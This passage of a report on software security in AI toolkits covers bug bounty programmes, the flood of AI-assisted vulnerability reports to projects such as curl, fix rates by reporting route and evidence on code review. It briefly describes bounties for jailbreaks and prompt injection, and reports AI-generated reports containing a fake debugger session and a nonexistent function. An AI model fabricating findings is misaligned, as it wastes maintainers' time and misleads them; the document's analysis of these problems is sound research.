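| Hunters press for quick approval | 12 | 0.113 |
| Fixes are difficult to test | 5 | 0.112 |
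| Hunters overstate the severity | 9 | 0.096 |
| Reports are poor or spam | 22 | 0.094 |

The weights are close together, so the order is only a rough guide. A maintainer would put private reporting ahead of better security only 56% of the time (0.155 / 0.279). Finding a fix tied for seventh among the twelve burdens (weight 0.079), which is another reason to doubt that difficult patches explain Huntr's low fix rate. However, these maintainers mostly worked on non-AI software, and they ranked testing a fix much higher than finding one.

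Eleven of the 17 interviewees had received reports that exaggerated the severity of a flaw. Seven mentioned attacks that only an administrator could carry out, and an administrator rarely wants to sabotage the software. One maintainer fixed the flaw in a poor report and felt that the software's quality "has essentially not really been improved". Another couldn't find a fix and removed the feature. In a third maintainer's case, a hunter published the details on the same day as the patch, just before Christmas, when few users were likely to install updates.

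The bounties also had benefits. Three interviewees said that hunters had found old flaws, some of which had been in the code for ten years. Five had changed how they write or check code after dealing with reports. These changes could matter more than any single repair if they reduce the number of new defects, which the study did not measure.

Of the 51 maintainers, 38 had no security background and 29 had no sponsorship or public funding for their project. The maintainers most wanted a bounty platform to let them ask security experts or other maintainers for help with a review, which paying hunters more would not provide.

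All the maintainers in the first survey had confirmed at least one flaw through Huntr, and the second survey added only projects that had used another bounty programme. The study therefore provides little evidence about maintainers who never answered a report, and nobody has asked them why they didn't. If the explanation above is right, they are responsible for many of the unfixed AI flaws.

### Who pays in December 2026

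Bounty coverage has been uneven since Huntr's withdrawal. Google's open-source programme normally accepts reports on the company's own projects, including TensorFlow and JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, but it suspended reports of product flaws in October. The table lists offers confirmed by published rules or results. Other sponsors may also pay, particularly for flaws that affect their own services.

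| Toolkit | Confirmed source of money | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Huntr, for flaws in model files | Everything else, including shape checks and the distributed features |
| TensorFlow | Huntr, for flaws in model files; Google's programme is on hold | Flaws in the rest of the toolkit, until Google resumes |
| JAX | Google's programme, on hold | Product flaws, until Google resumes |
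| vLLM | None confirmed | Flaws in how the server handles requests |
| Hugging Face libraries | Huntr, for flaws in model files | Errors in training code, such as the one in gradient accumulation |
| NVIDIA's tools | Pwn2Own, for selected tools | Model Optimizer, for which NVIDIA offers thanks but no money |

Unpaid or separately funded searches for flaws can fill some of these gaps. *Issues found*, a list from the security company Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet project, includes many flaws in vLLM that let one request use far too much memory. In one case, a request could expand a small image into an enormous one. The entries link to proposed code changes, so vLLM's maintainers get a possible fix along with the report.

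Pwn2Own is a contest in which hackers attack chosen products for prizes. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which runs it, added AI targets in 2025. The Berlin contest in May 2026 had 13 AI targets, and contestants attempted ten of them, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and vLLM were not among the ten. The prizes for all categories, including browsers and operating systems, totaled a little under $1.3 million.

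Contestants did well against NVIDIA's software. Two of three attempts succeeded against its Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use graphics processors. Four teams attacked Megatron Bridge, which converts models between Hugging Face's format and NVIDIA's, and the last used a flaw that someone had already found. Teams said they had found many ways to exploit Megatron Bridge, but they needed only one to win, so the contest gave them little reason to hand over the others.

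A yearly contest also favours software that changes little, because a new version can break an attack that a team spent weeks developing. This made Ollama, a frequently updated program for running models on one's own computer, a less attractive target. One team still found two flaws in it, one of which was already known but unpatched. PyTorch and vLLM also change constantly, so adding them to the contest might not attract many entrants. The contest therefore gives hunters a reason to prefer older code, even though new defects come from new code.

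### Paying for bad behaviour by models

Some bounties pay people to make a model misbehave, such as by getting round its safety rules (a jailbreak) or showing that it treats groups of people unfairly. Many vendors are reluctant to accept such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% had a policy that mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies put prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, in scope 71% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% and false statements by the model 17%. Google's AI programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about forbidden content elsewhere. These bounties would not normally pay for a defect in PyTorch unless the defect let someone attack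 the vendor's own service.

A flaw may also affect several vendors at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, used different categories and rarely let people report anonymously. It proposes a single form that can send one report to several developers, security coordinators and public databases. The form accepts any flaw that could cause harm, with or without an attacker, so it might work better than a conventional bounty for a silent defect that distorts a safety test. The person who found the flaw shared by LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift could have used it to tell both projects at once. But each project would still need someone to check the report and write the fix, and FLARE-AI does not pay for either.

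## When reports outrun the people who check and fix them

Maintainers spend time on every report, even if it turns out to be wrong. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, estimated in passing that each report takes two to eight hours. He also said that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once.

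Suppose a project receives 40 reports a week and each takes four hours to check. Checking them all takes 160 hours, which is full-time work for four people. The project spends 80 hours per real defect if 5% of the reports are valid, and 25 hours if 16% are valid.

Maintainers also have to fix the real defects. The table assumes that the same project has only 80 hours a week for this work and that each real defect takes another ten hours to repair and announce.

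| Share of reports that are valid | Reports handled a week | Defects fixed a week | Reports added to the queue a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.8 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 16% | 14.3 | 2.3 | 26 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 4.4 | 31 |

Better reports lead to more fixes, but they also make the queue grow faster. When half the reports are valid, the team fixes only 22% of the real defects reported, compared with 44% when nearly all the reports are junk.

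### curl with and without a bounty

curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, has been through both kinds of overload. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure* (2026), estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project launched its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne. For many years the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that raises money from companies, paid the rewards. Hunters earned more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

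In earlier years, a little over 15% of reports to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people asked language models to find flaws and sent in the answers unchecked. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described one such report. It included a fake debugger session that seemed to show an attack on curl and named a function that did not exist. Rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000, and Stenberg thinks hunters labelled every flaw critical because they hoped to win the top reward.

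curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Far fewer reports arrived in February, but the project had also moved its reporting to GitHub, so Stenberg could not tell which change was responsible. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, noted that no reporter had since questioned the lack of pay.

The reports then got much better. In one week in April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. At four hours each, seven reports take 28 hours to check, before any fixes. Soon Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife was worried about his hours.

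In July, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that this brought them great relief and had virtually no drawbacks, although he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, the worst of which could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with the company's scanner, and curl paid no reward. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn show that by November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty produced in nearly seven years.

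### Did curl need to pay?

curl clearly did not need to pay for reports in 2026. It is harder to say whether ending the payments improved them, because AI tools were improving at the same time. HackerOne's figures also show that Ruby, Node and Rails, which still paid bounties, had no rise in reports like curl's in 2025, so a reward alone does not attract a flood of junk. Someone in the audience at Stenberg's talk said that their project had never had a bounty but had seen a 600% increase in such reports, Brockmeier writes.

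AI has made it easier to search for flaws, so the prestige of finding one in curl, or the publicity for a security product, may now be enough to attract reports without rewards. The security company Aisle alone has found at least 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw in a little-known experiment tracker brings much less prestige, and finding a silent error in a gradient would probably not impress a security company's customers. Curl's experience in 2026 also does not show that people would have reported its first 87 vulnerabilities without rewards, since most of those who found them had to search without today's tools.

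### Other programmes that paused

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 HackerOne had suspended some of its own submission channels under pressure from AI-assisted reports. Lbath and colleagues list HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty among the sources reporting that bugs are now found faster than they can be fixed. Huntr closed its open-source bounty in June.

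Google paused submissions of product flaws to its open-source bug bounty on 1 October. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the pause does not affect reports sent before that date. Google may still accept flaws in some cloud-related code through its cloud programme, and its Patch Rewards programme remains open. The company has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

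Google said that the vast majority of its automated reports were invalid. In the same month, Stenberg wrote that junk reports to curl had practically disappeared. Google was still offering money for reports and curl was not, which fits the theory that rewards attract junk, but Google's programme also covered many more projects. The share of valid reports also varies widely between projects, from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library, according to Lbath and colleagues.

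### AI in ordinary bug reports

Liu and colleagues looked beyond security, using language models to classify 120,918 public bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 open-source projects. They chose 100 of the projects at random from popular ones on GitHub and added the Linux kernel. The share of reports with signs of AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because not everyone who uses AI mentions it.

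The total number of reports stayed roughly stable, so the flood seems to consist mainly of security reports, which people often send privately. Projects written in Python received 47.5% of the AI-involved reports but only 23.8% of all reports. This may be a concern for AI toolkits, many of which are written largely in Python.

Among reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, 61% of the AI-involved ones were valid, compared with 51% of the rest. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared reports from the same project and quarter. When people used AI to reproduce or test the bug, the odds that the report was valid were 2.25 times as high (95% interval 1.16 to 4.38), which is equivalent to raising a 50% chance to 69%. This is only an association, and people who reproduce a bug may also be more careful in other ways. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference.

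Reproducers, the scripts or inputs meant to trigger a bug, were less reliable when AI wrote them. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the explicitly AI-generated reproducers (8 of 34), compared with 5.14% of the others. The AI-generated sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Maintainers had given no clear verdict on 62% of the 396 reports of bugs that AI had discovered on its own. Of the 160 reports closed within 90 days, 71 had neither a verdict nor a comment. About half of the AI-discovered bugs were found by reading source code, and only 14% came from a problem someone ran into while using the software. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a bug that hasn't affected anyone. Leaving these reports uninvestigated is risky for silent defects, which may affect users without their noticing.

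### How reports arrive and whether anyone fixes them

Lbath and colleagues compared what happened to reports that reached developers by different routes. Two of these routes, OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, use fuzzing, which automatically runs software on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures. OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for open-source projects that sign up, and syzbot tests the Linux kernel.

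| Route and programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Built into the project's own work** | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| **Selected reports to outside maintainers** | | |
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Google's AI system Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI bug-finding project | 62 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports to outside maintainers** | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
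| Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| The AI security company XBOW, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

These are shares of all reports, some of them invalid, so they understate the fix rate as defined here. The programmes also differ in many ways besides delivery. Project Zero picks serious flaws and sets a public deadline. Many of the reports from Anthropic and Patch the Planet are recent, so maintainers have had less time to deal with them.

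OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are probably the fairest comparison, since both use fuzzing, both predate AI bug hunters and both figures cover the first 90 days. OSS-Fuzz's reports were nearly three times as likely to lead to a fix. Its users had asked for the service, and it fits the way they work, but kernel bugs may also be harder to repair. Syzbot's low rate shows that bulk reports were going unfixed long before AI began writing them.

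Companies that sell software have mostly kept up. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, and each year from 2016 to 2026 the median fix took between 96 and 119 days. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only 28 flaws in six weeks. Chrome now fixes outsiders' reports slightly faster than it did in 2020–2023. Most open-source projects have fewer paid staff than these companies. Anthropic's two rows alone contain about 4,460 reports without a fix.

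### Remedies and the evidence for them

Many bounties now require hunters to prove that a flaw is real. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this should help, but Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence as weak because nobody has measured the results at the two programmes they cite that adopted the rule. Proof used to show that the reporter had done some work, but now it takes "just a prompt or two", according to Stenberg. A script that reproduces a defect also does not show that the defect is serious. In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports with reproducers. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the change suggested in the last report would have created the flaw it warned about.

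A maintainer can run a script much faster than they can read several pages of explanation. Liu and colleagues tested their advice by sending projects 53 reports on bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. Before sending each report, they ran the reproducer on the latest version and checked that they were using the software correctly. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the reports and rejected two, and most of the rest were still awaiting a decision. The test had no comparison group, and crashes found by fuzzing are easier to prove than most defects.

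Limits based on reputation have worked poorly at curl. The project asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports, reporters stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In December 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne sent Stenberg a neatly written report of a memory error that did not exist, and he spent much of a day dismissing it. Stricter limits would also shut out newcomers, who received most of the credit for vulnerabilities published in 2026.

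Hunters already weigh the reward they can expect from a report, and a deposit adds a loss if the report fails. Suppose a hunter thinks a report has a 5% chance of earning $500, for an expected reward of $25. With a $30 deposit, the expected loss is 0.95 × $30 = $28.50, so the report isn't worth sending. A hunter with a 50% chance would still send it. But if the hoped-for reward is $10,000, the deposit must exceed $526 to deter the hunter with a 5% chance, and few honest volunteers would risk that much. curl decided against charging reporters. Stenberg expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Deposits are not among the 15 remedies that Lbath and colleagues graded.

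A sponsor could pay experts to check reports before maintainers see them. Anthropic's figures are the closest thing to a test of this: 25% of the reviewed reports were fixed, compared with 5% of those sent directly to maintainers. Lbath and colleagues do not say whether the reports in the two groups were equally old or serious, so review may explain only part of the gap. Paid triage also saves maintainers less time as the share of valid reports rises. In the example of 40 reports a week, screening out all the invalid ones saves 152 hours if 5% are valid, but only 80 hours if half are, and maintainers still have 20 defects to fix.

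Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on review and patches than on finding more defects, though they call this an untested deduction. They grade the evidence for AI-written patches that people review as moderate. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, although only 24% of its reports have led to a fix so far. A ready patch probably helps, but Trail of Bits may also have written patches for the easier defects first.

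Patches submitted with bug reports are often wrong. Liu and colleagues found that even in valid reports, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the proposed fixes, and that they were less likely to use a fix if AI had written it. Some of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix, and eleven of the reported bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. Aisle's staff, by contrast, have worked closely with curl's maintainers and written several dozen changes to its code, an experience Stenberg describes as entirely positive.

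Since 26 October curl has also asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. The amount of work stays the same, and attackers have more time to use a flaw before users can install the fix. Stenberg accepts that risk because these flaws do limited damage in curl. A toolkit's maintainers would find this risk harder to judge, because they often don't know whether a hospital or a car maker is running their code.

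## How structured code review works and how many defects it catches

If a reviewer catches a defect before release, nobody has to report it, write an advisory or install an update. Reviewers can also find defects that no bounty would pay for, such as a wrong gradient. But review takes a lot of skilled people's time, and reviewers still miss many defects.

### Formal inspection

The most thorough kind of review dates from 1976, when IBM's Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, gave each member of a four-person team a role. The moderator runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project. The designer planned the program, the coder wrote it, and the tester is responsible for testing it. They inspect finished code in four steps:

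1. **Preparation.** Each person studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, using a list of common mistakes and the clues that give them away.
2. **Meeting.** One person, usually the coder, explains the code in their own words at about 150 lines an hour, covering every branch. When someone spots an error, the moderator writes it down and the team moves on without looking for a solution.
3. **Rework.** The coder fixes every error in the moderator's report.
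4. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the code has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Meetings last no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that. Fagan also insists that managers never use the results to judge programmers.

Explaining code aloud could expose some silent defects. For example, a coder who had to state the size of each scan might have noticed that PyTorch's AvgPool3d code left out the depth.

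Fagan tested the method on part of an operating system. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code that had gone through a walk-through, a looser meeting led by the programmer who wrote the code. Programmers' productivity rose by 23%, even counting the time spent on inspections, because they fixed errors early. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements and later testing found another 8, so inspections caught about 82% of the errors found. On a systems project at IBM, they caught about two thirds.

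These percentages leave out errors that nobody found. Nobody reported an error in Aetna's program during its first six months of use, so few serious ones probably remained, but a silent error could have gone unnoticed. Fagan was also testing his own method at his own company, and he did not assign code to inspections or walk-throughs at random.

Fagan thought reviewers found far more errors in the meeting than while preparing for it. According to Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, later research suggests that they find most defects while preparing and use the meeting mainly to combine their lists. If so, reviewers can work separately, as most now do.

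### Reviewing each change

Most projects now review each proposed change before merging it. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, describe how this works in the review tool Gerrit. The author uploads a change. The author then picks reviewers, Gerrit picks them for their expertise, or people volunteer. Reviewers comment on the change and score it, and the author uploads a new version if necessary. A person or an automatic system also runs tests. Gerrit merges the change once it has the approvals the project requires, often one from a reviewer and one from a tester.

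Nobody has to prepare, use a checklist or read at a particular speed. Reviewers also see different things from inspectors.

| | Formal inspection | Review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| What people read | A whole module, with its design documents | The changed lines, plus as much nearby code as the reviewer chooses |
| What they are well placed to find | Errors anywhere in the module, including missing steps | Mistakes in new code, before any user runs it |
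| What they tend to miss | Problems that involve other modules, or assumptions that the whole team shares | Old defects, and missing code that the change does not touch |

Missing code is an important kind of defect, and a screen that highlights changed lines cannot highlight it. About half the errors in Aetna's program were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. PyTorch's EmbeddingBag was also missing checks.

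Developers at Microsoft have complained that reviewers often discuss minor logic errors instead of deeper design problems. Researchers there found that many reviews turn up nothing serious enough to stop a change (Thompson, 2017, *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*). Reviews have other benefits, such as spreading knowledge of the code, but those don't directly remove defects.

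### Whether reviewed code has fewer defects

McIntosh and colleagues looked for a link between review and later defects in four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, for building applications; VTK, for 3D graphics; and ITK, for image analysis. They divided each release into components (folders of code) and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression to estimate the effect of review while allowing for factors such as component size, complexity and past defects.

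Components with more reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. The raw numbers are even less consistent. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many components had at least one defect after release.

| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
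| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In ITK, fully reviewed components were more likely to have a defect, perhaps because developers were changing them more. The raw shares of components with defects do not adjust for such differences, but they show that full review does not rule out defects.

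The quality of the review also seems to matter. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes that nobody had discussed tended to have more defects, and this held in all three releases with enough data. In Qt 5.0.0, components in which developers had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves, as authors, had an estimated five extra defects. The researchers rounded every estimate up, so an estimate of five could mean just over four, and an estimate of one could mean almost none. A longer version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), also found a link between reviewers' expertise and software quality.

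Past defects were a much better predictor than review coverage. When the researchers removed past defects from their model of Qt 5.0.0, a standard measure of the model's fit worsened by 106 points, compared with 9 when they removed review coverage.

Thompson studied far more projects, expanding on an earlier paper with David Wagner. He took a random sample of active GitHub repositories and kept 2,881, with 464,280 issues (bug reports and other requests) and 354,548 pull requests. He used a neural network to estimate how many issues concerned security. Projects that had merged ten more pull requests without review had 3.0% more issues and 1.7% more security issues, after adjusting for differences such as project size, age and popularity. The median project had only two unreviewed pull requests, and a similar project with none would be expected to have only about 0.3% fewer security issues.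 Projects with more review comments per pull request had fewer issues overall, but not fewer security issues.

These links do not prove that review prevents defects. A well-run project probably reviews more of its code and also tests it better, so a simple comparison can mistake the effect of testing for the effect of review. Qt's serial-port code shows a similar problem. Reviewers had seen at most 10% of the changes to its nine components, which had many defects. But much of that code had started out in an experimental area with lax rules, so it may have been worse before anyone decided whether to review it.

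The bias can also run the other way. Thompson cites research on Chromium in which files with vulnerabilities had more reviewers than other files. Developers probably asked more people to review risky code, and the extra reviewers are unlikely to have caused the vulnerabilities.

### Projects that started reviewing

To get better evidence of whether code review affects security issues, Thompson studied 102 projects in which the share of changes that someone reviewed suddenly rose from under 25% to between 50% and 75%. He compared these with 1,576 projects that continued to review less than 25%. The table shows how many security issues his model predicts for the later period, for projects that are otherwise typical.

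| Security issues in the earlier period | Later, with little review | Later, with moderate review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| 50 | 33.7 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 187.7 | 38.2 |

Moderate review is associated with fewer security issues only in projects that already had many. The predictions for moderately reviewed projects and the comparison group are equal at about 29 earlier issues. The average project in the comparison group had 12.5, so for an average project, starting to review was associated with more reported security issues.

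Thompson suggests that projects that start reviewing changes may also attract more users and contributors, who report more problems. That would raise the number of defects found, even if fewer remained. Another 42 projects went further and reviewed at least 75% of their changes, but showed no significant effect on security issues. For those of the 42 that already had many issues of all kinds, the model predicts more issues later than for similar projects with little review. These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few projects.

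A better experiment would randomly assign half of a large group of projects to start reviewing every change. Thompson describes such a trial but considers it difficult and possibly too expensive. Researchers have instead run smaller controlled experiments. McIntosh and colleagues cite one on student projects, in which code quality improved after the students began inspecting designs and code.

### What reviewers notice

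An easier method is to plant defects in code and see who finds them. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues had 30 developers search a web application that contained known and planted vulnerabilities. No developer found them all, and Thompson notes that experience made no statistically significant difference to their performance. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones (a correlation of 0.39). A project that hires people because they report a lot may therefore have more false alarms to check.

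In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a change to review in a program that manages employees' holidays. Some received a version with SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. In the other version, an employee could buy a negative number of days off and receive money instead of paying. Both versions failed to check their input.

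| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning that the code had a vulnerability | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Reviewers found the well-known flaw much more often than the other, although both are equally simple to fix. This is a concern for AI toolkits, where many missing checks involve tensor shapes and aren't associated with a well-known attack that would remind reviewers to look for them.

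The warning seemed to help, but these reviewers also looked at the code a second time. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects by randomly dividing 150 people into four groups and having each person review the same change once. The code wrote sensitive information to a log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Found the leak to the log | Found the weak password protection |
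|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, plus a 7-item checklist for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking participants to look for security problems made a large difference and took almost no effort. The checklists added no significant benefit, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws. A checklist question doesn't help reviewers who don't know the answer, and some participants who missed the weak password protection said they hadn't known that MD5 was unsafe.

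Earlier experiments on checklists had mixed results. In one, checklists helped undergraduates find more defects and halved their false alarms, while other experiments found no difference. A checklist may be more useful to someone who doesn't otherwise know what to look for.

These experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than the GitHub studies because participants were randomly assigned their instructions. But they used short pieces of unfamiliar code, and many participants dropped out. Developers reviewing their own project might do better, since they know the code and have more at stake, or worse, since they are busy.

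The researchers also counted a flaw as found when a reviewer noted it. CIO's *Rethinking software development, testing and inspection* reports that an older experiment at Bell Laboratories, which compared review teams of different sizes, did not count findings that nobody fixed, since those had no effect on the released code. The reviewers in the holiday and password experiments fixed nothing, so none of their findings would count under that stricter standard.

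Reviewers rarely raise security in everyday reviews. Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concern possible security flaws. *A security perspective on code review* traced 114 security issues recorded in Chromium and 71 that reviewers had missed, so flaws get past review even in a project with a large security team.

Maintainers of an AI toolkit could ask reviewers to look for wrong numbers as well as security problems. Such an instruction might help, although nobody has tested it on silent defects. Reviewers would also need the right knowledge. Asking whether the average is correct would be a good check on the gradient-accumulation code in Transformers, but only a reviewer who knew that the pieces of a batch could differ in length would have seen that it was wrong.

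### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose each reviewer catches half the defects. If they work independently, a second reviewer also catches half of what the first one missed, so together they miss

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

or a quarter. This assumes that all defects are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half are easy, with a 90% chance that any given reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each reviewer still catches 50% on average, but two reviewers together miss

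½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.9² = 0.41.

| Reviewers | Missed if all defects are equally hard | Missed if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 13% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |

In general, the share of defects that two reviewers both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in the miss rate across defects. Here that is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

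In the holiday experiment, a reviewer had a 65% chance of finding the SQL injection and a 21% chance of finding the negative-number flaw. If a program had equal numbers of both, one reviewer would miss 57% of them. Two reviewers would miss 37%, compared with 32% if the flaws were equally hard to find. Five would miss about 1% of the SQL injections but 30% of the negative-number flaws. A project might do better to find one person who knows about the harder kind of flaw than to add more reviewers.

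Shared blind spots also affect estimates of how many errors remain. Fagan suggests that if inspections usually catch half the errors and a team finds ten in a module, about ten are left. This is a reasonable estimate for familiar kinds of error, but a team may find nothing because it didn't know what to look for.

### How long it takes to read a toolkit

McIntosh and colleagues treated any review faster than 200 lines an hour as too hasty, a limit based on earlier research. Debian's counts for PyTorch 2.6.0 add up to about 2.18 million lines of Python and C++. One person reading every line at that speed would need

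2,180,000 / 200 = 10,900 hours.

At 1,600 working hours a year, that comes to about seven person-years. But nobody can concentrate on code all day, and Fagan allowed only two two-hour meetings a day. At four hours a day for 220 days a year, the reading takes about 12 person-years.

A formal inspection takes much more time. For every thousand lines, four people each spend 8 hours preparing and 6.7 hours in meetings, and Fagan allows another 16 hours for rework. The total is about 75 hours per thousand lines, or roughly 100 person-years for PyTorch and 50 for ITK, which has 1.1 million lines. Fagan considered his rates for systems programs conservative, and Aetna's teams inspected business software about four times as fast, but PyTorch's low-level code is probably closer to an operating system than to business software.

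Reviewers can keep up with a fast-changing codebase only by reviewing each change. If they tried to review all the code at once, much of it would have changed by the time they finished. Developers made 10,163 changes to Qt 5.0.0's release branch in the six months before its release.

Inspecting only the riskiest code is more realistic. By the same calculation, inspecting 5% of PyTorch would take about five person-years. Fagan recommended starting with the modules where earlier inspections or tests had found the most errors, and the Qt results support using past defects as a guide. This approach would have missed MONAI's unsafe loading code if nobody had yet reported a flaw there, so a project should also inspect code that handles untrusted files or computes gradients. Outside auditors with a few weeks have to choose even more carefully.

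### The Mars rover

NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012, had more than 2 million lines of code, according to EEJournal's *NASA scrubbed Mars Rover code clean*. PyTorch's codebase is about as large. The team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to review the rover's code before a mission in which one small error could have destroyed the spacecraft.

To make mistakes less likely, the team first studied the software failures of earlier space missions and wrote a short set of coding rules, no more than 31 for the flight software, aimed at the kinds of mistake that had caused those failures. One rule requires every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a program can verify. Another requires assertions, which are statements that must be true at a given point in the code. About 2% of the rover's code was assertions, and they stayed enabled during the flight. If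 one failed, the spacecraft normally went into a safe state while engineers looked for the cause.

Four analysis programs then checked all the code every night. Their warnings overlapped surprisingly little, so each program caught problems the others missed. Human reviewers saw the warnings next to the code and could concentrate on design, where human judgment is better than automated analysis. The reviewers wrote their comments separately, and the programmer responsible for the module had to agree, disagree or ask for a discussion. Each review needed only one meeting, to settle the unresolved comments.

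Between 2008 and 2012 the team held 145 reviews, covering about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 reports from tools. About 84% led to a change in the code, and the rate was almost the same for people and tools. Programmers disagreed with 12.3% of the comments and reports, but a third of these objections, which would otherwise have stood, were overruled at the final meeting.

The 84% is much higher than the share of valid reports in most bounties, but the two figures are not equivalent. A rover programmer might change a line because it broke a coding rule, even if it would never have caused a failure. There was also no second rover with only ordinary code reviews to compare against, so the number of defects this process prevented is unknown. The process did not find every defect either. EEJournal quotes the view that a fourth review of the same software will still find something the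 first three missed.

Some defects are almost impossible to find by reading code. The rover ran 120 tasks at once, and errors can depend on the order in which their steps run. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. The team therefore used a model checker, a program that searches the possible orders for one that breaks a stated requirement. It found several defects in critical parts of the software. The same tool took about 12 seconds to expose an error in an algorithm published with a four-page proof of correctness.

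AI toolkits also run many operations in parallel, but their developers would find it hard to copy the full process. The rover's software had one user and one set of hardware, and its developers had to pass an exam before working on it. PyTorch, by contrast, runs on many kinds of hardware and accepts changes from many contributors.

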